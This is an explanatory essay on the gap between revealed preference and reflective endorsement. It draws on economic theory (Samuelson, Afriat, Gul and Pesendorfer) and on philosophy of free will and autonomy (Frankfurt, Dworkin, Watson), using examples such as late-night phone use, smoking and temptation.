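# Revealed preference and reflective endorsement: when a choice counts as free, and how to tell whether people endorse what they do

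## What does a choice have to do with what a person wants?

In economics, a revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chose when the alternatives were available. In philosophy, reflective endorsement is a person's considered approval of her own conduct or of the desire behind it. The two usually match. For example, someone who orders soup usually wants it and is content with the choice afterwards. They differ when people repeatedly do, without being forced, what they say they do not want to do. Common examples are smoking, gambling and late-night phone use.

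A woman goes to bed meaning to watch one short video on her phone. She watches for two hours, then says "I wish I hadn't," but does the same thing the next night.

On one reading, the viewing shows what she wants. She could have gone to sleep at any point, and on the second night she knew how the first had ended. Her regret may be sincere, but perhaps she only wishes the two hours had done her no harm. On the other reading, her considered judgement shows what she wants. She thought about the evening beforehand and settled on one video, and she came to the same view when she thought about it afterwards. The two hours of viewing went against what she wanted. If she regrets the second night as well, her judgement is hard to dismiss as a passing mood.

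The example is realistic, though two hours is near the extreme for a single session. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, most of them undergraduates, for a week and collected survey answers on 1,445 social media sessions. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes and the longest 149. People mainly regretted spending more time than they had intended. The gap they perceived between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36), and when the researchers put both into one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Participants also regretted sessions between midnight and ten in the morning more, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Participants judged the gap afterwards, so some may have remembered a stricter plan because they felt bad. Still, viewing time alone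 would have been a poor guide to what they regretted.

### Choices and statements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody, concerns value rather than fact, and compares one thing with another. To prefer sleep, a person must want it more than something else, such as another video. An observer can ask someone how she ranks the two, which yields a stated preference, or watch what she does and infer a revealed one. In an imagined example from *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford insists that he loves classical music, but his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year.

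Economists tend to trust the listening record, with good reason. Choosing means giving up at least the alternative, whereas talking requires no sacrifice and leaves room for showing off. In another of Stafford's examples, people say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal. The woman loses sleep to watch her videos, which is at least some evidence that she cares about them.

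But a choice can be a mistake. Somebody who accidentally stirs salt into her coffee does not prefer salty coffee, and somebody who fails to stop a feed that plays the next video automatically has not obviously decided anything. Choices also depend on circumstances, such as how much money a person has. Stafford retells a joke about an economist whose friend sees a sports car at a dealership and says he would really like one. "No you wouldn't," the economist replies, because the friend has never bought one. Everybody else understands that the friend wants the car but doesn't have the money.

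The woman's judgment of her evening is appealing for a different reason. When she puts the phone down, she can weigh the whole two hours against the sleep she lost, which no single tap required her to do. But she may have taken that judgment from other people. Wirz, Nguyen and Möri (2026), in *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix*, surveyed 415 people and found that watching short videos in a row was associated with more negative self-evaluation, less recovery from daily stress and lower well-being than watching long-form video in a row. They had predicted the more negative self-evaluation partly because public debate ties TikTok to declining mental health, while Netflix uses "binge-watching" to advertise its series. A survey of this kind cannot separate how much worse viewers felt because of the videos from how much worse they felt because they had learned to disapprove of them.

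Revealed preference and reflective endorsement both began as answers to practical problems. Economists once largely assumed that people choose by expected pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should settle for the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define even that order by choices alone. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he hoped to tell from consumers' choices whether a price change had left them better off. The idea of endorsement descends from the older ideal of self-mastery, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces from Greece onwards. Plato pictured the reasoning part of the soul as a human being who ought to govern a lion and a many-headed beast. Kant held that a will is autonomous when it obeys a law it gives itself, and he counted feelings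 and inclinations as outside influences. In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin kept self-rule but dropped Kant's moral law, and asked only whether a person endorses the desire she acts on. They wanted to know which decisions deserve protection from other people's interference.

### Four questions about one evening

Much of the disagreement about the woman comes from treating four questions as one. Was she free of force and deception? Did she want to do it? Does she endorse having done it? Was it good for her?

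In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) complained that economists give each person in their models one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asked. He thought that a man with no use for the distinctions between them would be a bit of a fool, however consistent his choices.

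| Case | Free of force and deception? | Wanted? | Endorsed? | Good for the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman watches videos for two hours | Yes | Yes, at the time | No | Doubtful |
| A man hands his wallet to a robber with a knife | No | Only to avoid the knife | Yes, as the sensible thing to do | Better than a wound |
| A daughter sits up night after night with her dying father | Yes | No, she dreads it | Yes | No, it wears her out |
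| A contented smoker lights another cigarette | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A man raised to think rest is idleness takes a nap he badly needs | Yes | Yes | No, he scolds himself | Yes |

The nap example shows that people's considered judgements may not favour what is good for them. The daughter's case suggests that people do not always choose what benefits them, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point in discussing Sen's work. Because people also choose out of concern for others, for justice or for tradition, a single ranking cannot closely match both what they choose and how well their own lives go. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) likewise argues that it makes no sense to define preferences by expected benefit to oneself, and he also criticises defining them by choices.

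Some of the table's answers are less firm than they look. The robbery clearly involves force, but Stafford borrows a harder case from Tom Slee's book *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart*. Two friends are walking in remote country when one falls down a well. The other offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars, and he agrees to pay. Nobody pushed him or lied to him. His agreement shows that he would rather lose a million dollars than die in the well, but not that he is content with the price. He would certainly rather have had the rope for free. A choice shows only how a person ranks the available options. By midnight, the woman's only options may have been watching another video or lying awake in the dark. Her plan to watch one video and then go straight to sleep may no longer have been possible.

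"Want" is an even looser word. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, points out that "A wants to X" can be true even if A feels nothing at the prospect of X, does not know that he wants to X, believes that he does not want to, or also wants to refrain. The sentence can mean that A has this desire among many others, or that this is the desire that moves him to act. In the second sense, even the daughter wants to do what she is doing, because she would not be sitting there unless some desire had brought her. The woman also wanted to do what she did, but that settles very little about her, because she wanted to sleep too.

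Her desire to watch and her desire to sleep are both first-order desires, meaning desires to do something. She may also have a second-order desire, a desire about her desires. She might wish, for example, that the phone had no pull on her. People without such a wish can still regret what they did. A woman who is happy to enjoy short videos may be sorry only that she watched them the night before an exam. "I wish I hadn't" could therefore be a complaint about the desire, the two hours or the timing. The regrets that Ahmed and colleagues recorded fit the last two complaints best, since they rose when people went on longer than planned and as the night got later.

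Endorsing a desire or an action means approving of it, which is more than admitting to it. Someone who sighs "that's me, I'm hopeless with my phone" is admitting to a habit without approving of it.

What is good for her depends partly on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes views that define welfare by a person's material conditions, by the satisfaction of her wishes, and by mental states such as happiness. If happiness is the measure, one could in principle find out how she felt during the videos and the next day. If satisfied wishes are the measure, the original dispute remains, because she wanted to keep watching and also wished she had stopped, and somebody must decide which wish counts.

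### Autonomy, freedom of action and responsibility

Autonomy means governing oneself by motives that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which depends on whether a person can act without constraint and, on some accounts, whether she has the means to act effectively. Autonomy depends on whether the desires that move her are independent and authentic.

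Freedom of action and command over one's own motives can each exist without the other. An animal may be free to run in any direction it wants, as Frankfurt remarks, but nobody thinks it has a view about which of its urges it should act on. Suppose someone has secretly locked the woman's bedroom door, and she stays in bed because she wants to sleep and is glad to want it. She has lost some freedom of action without knowing it, but she has as much command over her motives as before.

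Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, explains why freedom of action can seem inadequate by itself. If being free is being able to do what one wants, then a person does freely whatever she does intentionally, since she was evidently able to do it. That would include behaviour that people attribute to addictions, manias and phobias, where they are inclined to say that the person was not in control. This objection shows that there is more to say about a person's action than that nobody stopped her, but it does not prove that autonomy is separate from freedom, because Watson thinks this view of freedom is correct once suitably qualified.

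Responsibility is a separate question from autonomy, although some philosophers tie the two closely together. Someone with no grasp of right and wrong may still run her own life, so she might do wrong autonomously without being to blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes. It also seems possible to be to blame for something one did not do autonomously. Suppose the woman oversleeps after the second night and a colleague has to cover her shift. The colleague may accept that she was hardly governing herself at one in the morning, and still blame her for taking the phone to bed when she knew what had happened the night before.

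The woman's responsibility doesn't have to shrink because someone else contributed. In an example from Frankfurt, either of two switches will turn on a light, and two people, unaware of each other, each flick one at the same moment. Neither is solely responsible for the light going on, but Frankfurt thinks each is fully responsible. If he is right, one can criticise either the woman or the people who designed the video feed without excusing the other.

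A last distinction is between the autonomy of a person as a whole and autonomy in a single activity. Some philosophers use "autonomy" only for the whole person and speak of freedom when they mean particular acts. Others use it for single activities as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers. They are autonomous people in general, who hold opinions, keep promises and run their own affairs, but some of them cannot control their smoking. The distinction matters because a person's general standing as autonomous protects her from having others take over her decisions, and few adults would keep that standing if a failure in one activity were enough to lose it. The woman may have no more control over her phone at midnight than such a smoker has over his cigarettes, and she may still be the right person to decide about her job, her money and whether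 the phone stays in the bedroom.

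## What can be inferred about a person from choices alone?

Suppose an economist has a complete record of how the woman spent her evenings but has never heard her talk about them. Paul Samuelson wanted a theory of consumers that needed only such records. Economists who followed Pareto in working with rankings still made assumptions about them that nobody could observe, such as that the more tea a person already has, the less coffee she will give up for another cup. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe this, other than that it led to plausible demand curves. Economists who then used the assumption to explain those curves were arguing in a circle. Samuelson proposed to drop the rankings and put conditions directly on what people buy.

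### Consistent purchases

Economists now call his main condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this condition, a buyer who chooses bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y must never choose y when she can afford x. Suppose she buys x at prices p and y at prices q, and write p·x for the cost of x at prices p. If p·x ≥ p·y, then q·x > q·y, meaning that when she buys y, x must cost more than she is spending.

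In this example, a buyer of tea and coffee breaks the rule. The bundle (4, 2) means four packets of tea and two of coffee.

| Prices of tea and coffee | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

Both times she could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left over. If she prefers more to less, no single ranking fits both purchases. Her purchases don't show why she chose as she did. Her tastes may have changed, or she may take a high price as a sign of quality, since each time she bought more of whichever drink cost more. The shop may also have rearranged its shelves. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses a diner called Joe, who is more likely to take cake than fruit when the cafeteria displays the cake prominently.

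The weak axiom applies to two bundles at a time, so it does not rule out longer loops. A diner might take soup when the only alternative is salad, salad when the only alternative is a sandwich, and a sandwich when the only alternative is soup. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such loops with a stronger condition, and showed that it gave Samuelson's approach exactly the same implications for demand as the theory of rankings Samuelson had wanted to replace. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that in 1938 Samuelson said he could not see that the one implication his axiom failed to deliver mattered. After Houthakker's proof, he said he had always wanted a theory with all the implications of the old one.

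In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases, which is all that real data provide, is consistent with maximising some utility function exactly when it contains no loop of a certain kind. In such a loop, each bundle was bought when the next one cost no more, and at least one of the rejected bundles cost less than the one bought. A utility function here only gives higher numbers to bundles the buyer ranks higher, and doesn't measure pleasure. Afriat also showed how to construct one from the purchases, which lets economists predict what the buyer would choose at new prices, although many different functions fit the same list.

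Suppose a smoker spends $100 a week. When a pack costs $10, he buys seven and spends $30 on other things. When the price rises to $12, he buys six and spends $28 on other things. He could have bought the second bundle for $88 at the old price, but the first would have cost $114 at the new price, which is more than he had. His purchases satisfy the axiom, and Afriat's method will produce a utility function for him. But he has longed to quit for ten years. The contented smoker of the previous section could have bought the same things, and the same function would describe both men, so consistency does not establish endorsement. If the unhappy smoker quit for a week and then started again with prices and income unchanged, he would break the axiom, and his choices would look less consistent than those of a smoker who never tried to quit.

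### From choice to preference, and from preference to welfare

Anyone who concludes from a man's cigarette receipts that smoking is good for him makes two inferences. The first, from his choice to his preference, assumes that he knew his alternatives, was not mistaken about them, and meant to take what he took. The second, from his preference to his welfare, assumes that he was judging by what is good for him, rather than by duty or concern for somebody else, and that he judged correctly.

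The word "preference" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In an example of Hausman's, Jill would like wine with her dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that she preferred the water in one sense but not in another. Her behavioural preference, which reflects everything that moved her, including the promise, was for water. Her genuine preference, which reflects only what attracts or repels her, was for wine. People who loathe the dentist and go anyway are in the same position. Jill's choice is good evidence of her behavioural preference, but satisfying that preference need not make her any better off. Her genuine preference more plausibly bears on her welfare, but her choice didn't reveal it. We can therefore infer from her choice that the water was better for her only by switching from one sense of "preference"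 to the other.

An economist may still have reasons to go by what Jill chooses. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that one can defer to people's own views about what is good for them out of respect for their autonomy, or out of doubt that outsiders know better, while accepting that those views are sometimes wrong. These are reasons to let Jill order for herself, but they don't support the claim that the water was good for her.

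### Sen on motives and Hausman on beliefs

Amartya Sen attacked both inferences over two decades. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) he used the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence if he confesses, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both keep quiet because they live by a code against informing on friends. An observer who knew only their choices would infer that each cares about the other's sentence, even though each may care only about his own.

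*Rational Fools* (1977) turned this into a distinction between sympathy and commitment. If a person acts to stop someone being tortured because hearing about it makes her ill, she acts from sympathy, and her own welfare is at stake. If hearing about it leaves her no worse off but she acts because she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment. The two may look identical to an observer, which is one reason Sen objected to giving each person a single preference ranking. John Harsanyi had already allowed each person two, one for personal interests and one for ethical judgements, but, as *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains, Sen objected that this gives no guidance when the two conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves: "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments." A smoker who longs to quit has a ranking with cigarettes near the top,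 and he places that whole ranking below another in which they come last, but his purchases record only the ranking he acts on.

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices alone cannot establish even whether a person is consistent. Suppose a guest politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. His behavior looks inconsistent, since adding a second apple reverses his apparent preference between an apple and nothing, but it makes sense to anyone who knows about manners. One can restore his consistency by describing the first option as "taking the last apple", but that description comes from knowing his values rather than from observing his choices.

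Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself when he could have lived with Juliet, but he believes she is dead, so nobody infers that he preferred death to life with her. Nor does someone who salts her coffee because she mistakes the salt for sugar show that she prefers salty coffee. The woman with the phone may have been mistaken too. If she opened the app sure that she would stop after one video, her choice showed that she preferred one video to sleep, but not whether she preferred two hours of videos to sleep. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. He thought its defenders had confused the reasonable demand that theories be testable with a ban on mentioning mental states.

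One reply is that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs too. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes someone who has just watched a coin land heads three times. She can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second, which pays less on average if the coin is fair. After three tails she favors heads in the same way, and before any flips she takes whichever bet pays more on average. She evidently thinks that tails is due after a run of heads. Again after three heads, she prefers a bet paying four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one paying five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Once we know that she expects tails, we can infer that she likes oranges better, because she has in effect picked four oranges over five apples.

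The example weakens Hausman's objection but doesn't remove it. It assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, and none of her choices showed this. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, is more pessimistic than Hausman and argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if an observer could take the beliefs as given.

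### The case for "mindless" economics

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) oppose other economists' proposals to test economic theories with brain scans and to measure welfare by happiness instead of choice. They argue that if a theory inspired by evidence from psychology or neuroscience predicts new behaviour, economists can test it on behaviour, and the evidence that inspired it no longer matters. If the theory predicts nothing new about behaviour, it adds nothing to economics. On welfare, they say that standard economists take people's preferences as given and ask how well institutions serve them. They call telling people that they would be happier with different preferences "a form of social activism".

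This defence is stronger than its title suggests, because it gives up the claims that Sen and Hausman found hardest to believe. An economist of this school predicts a smoker's purchases and asks whether a market lets him make them. She need not hold that he enjoys smoking or is glad that he smokes. Beck adds a further attraction, which Thoma has argued for. A theory that makes no claims about what goes on in people's heads applies to them however they reach their decisions. Beck replies that economists could have that generality while still treating preferences as mental states, if they defined those states by what they do rather than by how the brain produces them. They could then also say that Jill ordered water because she preferred it. That explanation would be circular if her preference were only a pattern of ordering water.

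The dilemma also has a gap. In Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), the economics blogger Noah Smith gives the example of share prices, which swing more than simple theories predict. Investors' appetite for risk may keep changing, or their expectations may be irrational, and prices alone cannot show which explanation is right. A survey of expectations might, and if the answers also helped to forecast prices, evidence from outside the market would have changed what economists could predict. Smith also argues that deciding to measure welfare by choices is itself a moral decision. He grants that neuroscience had contributed little to economics by 2015. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of its content cannot show up in any choice procedure.

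### Choosing what to choose from

Gul and Pesendorfer's best answer to the charge that choices hide inner conflict came earlier. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, looked at choices between menus. In the morning a person picks a restaurant, and at lunchtime she picks a meal from what it serves. In the morning she would rather eat a salad, but she knows that by lunchtime she may crave a burger. They value a menu A by the formula

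U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u is her commitment ranking, which orders meals as she would if she could commit to one in the morning. Her temptation ranking, v, measures how strongly each meal tempts her at lunchtime. At lunch she eats whatever has the highest u + v. The last term subtracts the v of the most tempting meal on the menu, whether or not she eats it.

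Let the salad have u = 5 and v = 0. The burger has u = 1, with a pull of v = 3 on an ordinary day and v = 6 on a bad one.

| Menu | Burger's pull | She eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | none | Salad | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Burger only | 3 | Burger | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Both | 3 | Salad (5 against 4) | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Both | 6 | Burger (7 against 5) | 7 − 6 = 1 |

On the ordinary day she resists. Eating the salad with the burger in view takes effort that lowers her utility by 3, so she would give up as much as 3 units of utility to eat at a restaurant without burgers, although she would order the same salad there. On the bad day she gives in. She uses no self-control, but she eats a meal that she valued at only 1 in the morning, and she would give up as much as 4 units to have had the burger off the menu. A stronger craving makes lunch more of a struggle until the burger's pull reaches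 4. Beyond that point she gives in without a struggle, so a stronger craving makes her no worse off.

Someone who saw only the woman's lunches couldn't tell that she was tempted. On an ordinary day the salad scores 5 and the burger 4, so she eats the salad. A second woman, who feels no temptation and simply values a salad at 5 and a burger at 4, eats the same lunch. But in the morning the first woman will pay to avoid burgers, while the second doesn't care. An economist who records both the morning decision and the lunch can therefore detect the first woman's conflict. The same reasoning would apply to the woman in bed if she paid for a box that locks her phone away at eleven. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device, and there is field evidence on how many people want one.

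The formula fits a person's ranking of menus exactly when the ranking meets four conditions. Three adapt the usual requirements for choices under risk. The fourth, which Gul and Pesendorfer call Set Betweenness, is new: if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she must like the combined menu no more than A and no less than B. In the example, the combined menu is worth 2, which lies between 5 and 1. Someone without temptations would value the combined menu as much as the better of the two. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the condition excludes some plausible temptations. A dieter who doesn't know whether she will crave salt or sugar tonight may be worse off with broccoli, crisps and cake in the house than with just broccoli and crisps, or just broccoli and cake. She then ranks the combined menu below both of the smaller ones, which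 violates Set Betweenness.

Menu choices may not show what would make a person better off. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that if a person picks a menu with candy and an apple over a menu with just the apple, she cannot be better off with just the apple. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier without the candy but never removes it, because that would mean admitting she is too weak to resist. She makes the same choices as a person who isn't troubled by candy, and as a person who wrongly expects to have no difficulty with it. An economist cannot tell these three people apart with any amount of choice data, and needs other evidence or an assumption to decide which of them would benefit from a ban on candy.

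The commitment ranking shows what a person would settle on in advance, which is not necessarily what she endorses. She might book a vegetarian restaurant to please a friend while thinking there is nothing wrong with burgers.

### Preferences over preferences

Sen's rankings of rankings have recently acquired a mathematical form. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, takes as the thing to rank an act of choosing, written (x, A), which means willingly picking x from menu A and giving up the rest. To prefer "preferring coffee to beer" is to value the act of giving up beer for coffee above the act of giving up coffee for beer. Ji's conditions lead to the formula

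V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v now stands for the person's ideal ranking, not temptation, and r(A) is the option on the menu against which she judges her choice. Suppose an alcoholic gives coffee an ideal value of 1 and beer 0. If he compares his choice with the best option on the menu, choosing coffee scores 0 and choosing beer scores −1. He can feel guilt but never pride, and he would rather have no choice, because drinking beer when it is the only option scores 0. If he compares his choice with the worst option, coffee scores 1 and beer scores 0, so he can feel pride but not guilt.

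Most people probably fall between these extremes, and Ji derives an odd prediction for them. Someone dividing money with a stranger may take pride in choosing a fair split over a selfish one. If a third split is added that gives both of them more than either of the others, it is so obviously the best choice that she can take no pride in making it. She may then value her choice less than before, even though both of them get more money. If she cares enough about the act of choosing, she might even remove the best option from her own menu. Models in which people care only about outcomes and temptations cannot explain this removal.

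Ji also proposes a test in which a person who is about to receive money must appoint someone to divide it, after seeing how each candidate divided money with other people in the past. By ranking the candidates, he ranks their preferences. The test uses no menu choices or questions about feelings. It would test Ji's conditions, but the recipient wants a generous divider because he wants the money, so his ranking doesn't show whether he approves of his own preferences.

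The model also leaves out part of what people mean when they wish they were different. In one of Ji's examples, Amy may be upset that her husband chose not to do the dishes. She may also be upset that he dislikes doing them, even when he does them willingly. Ji's formula covers only the first complaint. A smoker who turns down cigarettes all day while craving every one already acts on the preference he would choose to have, but he may still wish the craving would go away.

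## Is a choice free when the person wants the desire behind it?

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), explains how a smoker who longs to quit can do what he wants when he lights a cigarette and still lack a kind of freedom that matters to him. If freedom were only the ability to do what one wants, he would be free every time he lit one.

### Desires about desires

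People have many first-order desires at once and act on few of them. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act. If someone wants both to get up and to stay in bed, and she stays in bed, her will is the desire to stay in bed, even if she despises herself for it.

People can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure beforehand that he can't get any. His second-order desire would concern his will only if he wanted the craving to make him take the drug. Frankfurt calls a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will a second-order volition.

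Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions, more than reason, distinguish persons from other creatures. A clever creature might work out how to get what it wants most without caring which of its desires is strongest. He calls such a creature a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes act wantonly.

A person has freedom of the will, the counterpart of freedom of action, if she can have the will she wants. In 1971 Frankfurt also required that she could have had a different will, so a lucky match between her will and her second-order volition is not enough. He argues that this account explains why anyone should care about free will, because people who lack it act on desires they would rather not have. He contrasts it with Roderick Chisholm's account, on which a free act begins with a brain event that the agent, rather than any earlier event, causes. Frankfurt objects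 that Chisholm gives no reason to deny that a rabbit performs the same miracle when it moves its leg. Frankfurt's own account is neutral about whether earlier causes determine everything people do, since those causes might happen to give some people the wills they want.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt compares three men with the same physical addiction, whose craving always wins.

| Addict | Is his will free? | Does he take the drug of his own free will? | Is he responsible? |
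|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | No | No | No |
| Wanton | No | No, though he does what he wants | No |
| Willing | No | Yes | He may be |

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. So he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is his. Frankfurt holds that people are responsible only for what they do of their own free will, so on his view this man is not responsible for taking the drug.

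The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. There is no will that he wants to have, so he lacks free will by default. In 1971, Frankfurt did not say whether the wanton addict is responsible. The verdict in the table follows from his later lecture *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005), where he argues that people become responsible only when they look at their own impulses and form some attitude to them.

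The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But it moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to, and by wanting this he has made the will his own. On this theory, a choice can be free even if the person could not have chosen anything else.

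### Dworkin's theory of autonomy

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar idea in the 1970s as a theory of autonomy. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice 1999) sets out its two conditions. A person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after reflecting on them critically, and nothing may have influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to her. The second condition rules out endorsements that come from manipulation. Frankfurt's theory does not rule them out, because he thinks what matters is how people now manage their desires, not how they acquired them. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt's approach as structural and Dworkin's as procedural.

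In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin used Odysseus to show that losing freedom can serve a person's autonomy. Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When they refuse to untie him, they restrict his freedom but help him live by the desires he wants to act on.

Dworkin had by then dropped the requirement that autonomous people identify with their desires. He came to think that autonomy is the capacity to ask whether one accepts one's motives, and to try to change them if one doesn't. A smoker who condemns his habit but keeps smoking can still have that capacity, so he may be autonomous on the later version but not on the earlier one. The later version avoids the earlier one's awkward implication that the smoker could become autonomous simply by dropping his objections.

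### Why stop at the second order?

Suppose the smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, then realizes he wishes this only because his friends sneer at smokers. He wishes he cared less about what they think. If his desire to smoke counts as his own only if he wants to have it, the same seems to be true of his wish to be rid of that desire, and so on without end.

Frankfurt foresaw this objection in 1971. He replied that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire. A man who wholly wants to be moved by his desire to work need not ask whether he wants to want this, because he has already decided that no such question remains. Watson found this reply unhelpful in his 1975 essay. If the man merely refuses to consider still higher orders, his stopping point is arbitrary. If his commitment is what makes the desire his own,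 then a higher-order desire isn't needed to explain why it is his.

Watson's second objection was that second-order volitions have no special authority, because they are only desires too. Adding them to a conflict adds more competing desires. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and she would then be a wanton with respect to those desires.

Frankfurt later answered the regress problem with an analogy from arithmetic, which *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) recounts. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the sum, then check the check. He may reasonably stop once his results agree and he has no grounds to expect a different one. In the same way, a person can stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict among them and expects none. This deals with the regress but is less help with the problem of authority, because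 the lack of conflict may only be evidence that she is easy to please, whereas matching sums are evidence that the total is right.

In 1992 Frankfurt stopped claiming that a decision has to end the series of higher-order desires. He now thought it was enough for a person to be satisfied with her condition, meaning that she has no tendency to change it. But someone too depressed to want anything changed also meets that description. Michael Bratman and David Velleman both objected that a person can have the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires out of depression or ennui, as Killmister notes in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*.

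### Values instead of higher desires

Watson distinguished what a person values from what she merely wants. For example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees anything in favour of the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they want, but want it more strongly than they value it.

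Watson therefore distinguished two systems within a person. Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produce her judgements about what is best to do. Her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, since nobody would believe that a man valued exercise if he never felt any inclination to do it, but they rarely match completely. A person is free to the extent that she can act on her values, so desires of her own that prevent this make her unfree.

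This account gives a better answer to the problem of authority. A person can reject some of her values, but only by relying on others. If she rejected them all, she would have no point of view from which to reject anything. She also does not need desires about her desires to form values, because people usually ask which course of action is worth taking and seldom ask which of their desires they want to act on. If she concludes that she should go to bed, the same reasons will lead her to want to act on her desire for sleep, so this second-order volition is a by-product of her judgement.

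Watson admits that valuing is hard to define. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe as part of a good life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. He treats some pangs of conscience as desires rather than values. For example, someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still feel averse to it after she no longer sees any reason to stay married. A strong desire can also influence a person's judgement while it lasts, so what she says then may not express her values.

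Charles Taylor's contribution to the same collection suggests a further difficulty, which is that a person has to decide which description of his conflict is true before anyone can say which of his values he has betrayed. A man who eats too much has one conflict if he sees his habit as degrading, and a different one if he just thinks that cake raises his cholesterol and stops him enjoying other things. Someone may tell him that his talk of degradation is a disguised childish fear of punishment, and he may reply that talk of cholesterol is a way to avoid looking at his life.

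The theory also seems to count too many choices as unfree. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later conceded that people may freely do something because it is thrilling or because they love doing it, even if they don't think it best. If so, a gap between what someone values and what she does is not enough to make her unfree. In a 1975 footnote, Watson had already said that his distinction could not by itself separate ordinary weakness of will from compulsion. Separating them would require knowing whether she was unable to act on her values or simply didn't.

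### Acceptance without approval

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics also object that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it means acknowledging that one has the desire, then people can identify with any addiction or any habit that others drilled into them, so identifying with a desire doesn't show whether a person is autonomous. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too strong, because people are responsible for many traits they don't approve of.

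Frankfurt's 2005 lectures offer an intermediate view. A person may accept a desire with approval or in "weary resignation", but in both cases she consents to its influence and takes responsibility for it as an expression of herself. This asks more of her than acknowledgement does. Frankfurt says that a desire gives a person a problem rather than a reason to act on it. A man horrified by a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves acknowledges the impulse but gives it no place among his reasons.

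People are wholehearted when they do what they want from motives they want to have, and nothing in them opposes the action or the motives. Frankfurt now defines freedom of the will as being wholehearted in this way. He compares it to what Spinoza called acquiescence in oneself, and grants that a wholehearted person can still suffer and fail terribly.

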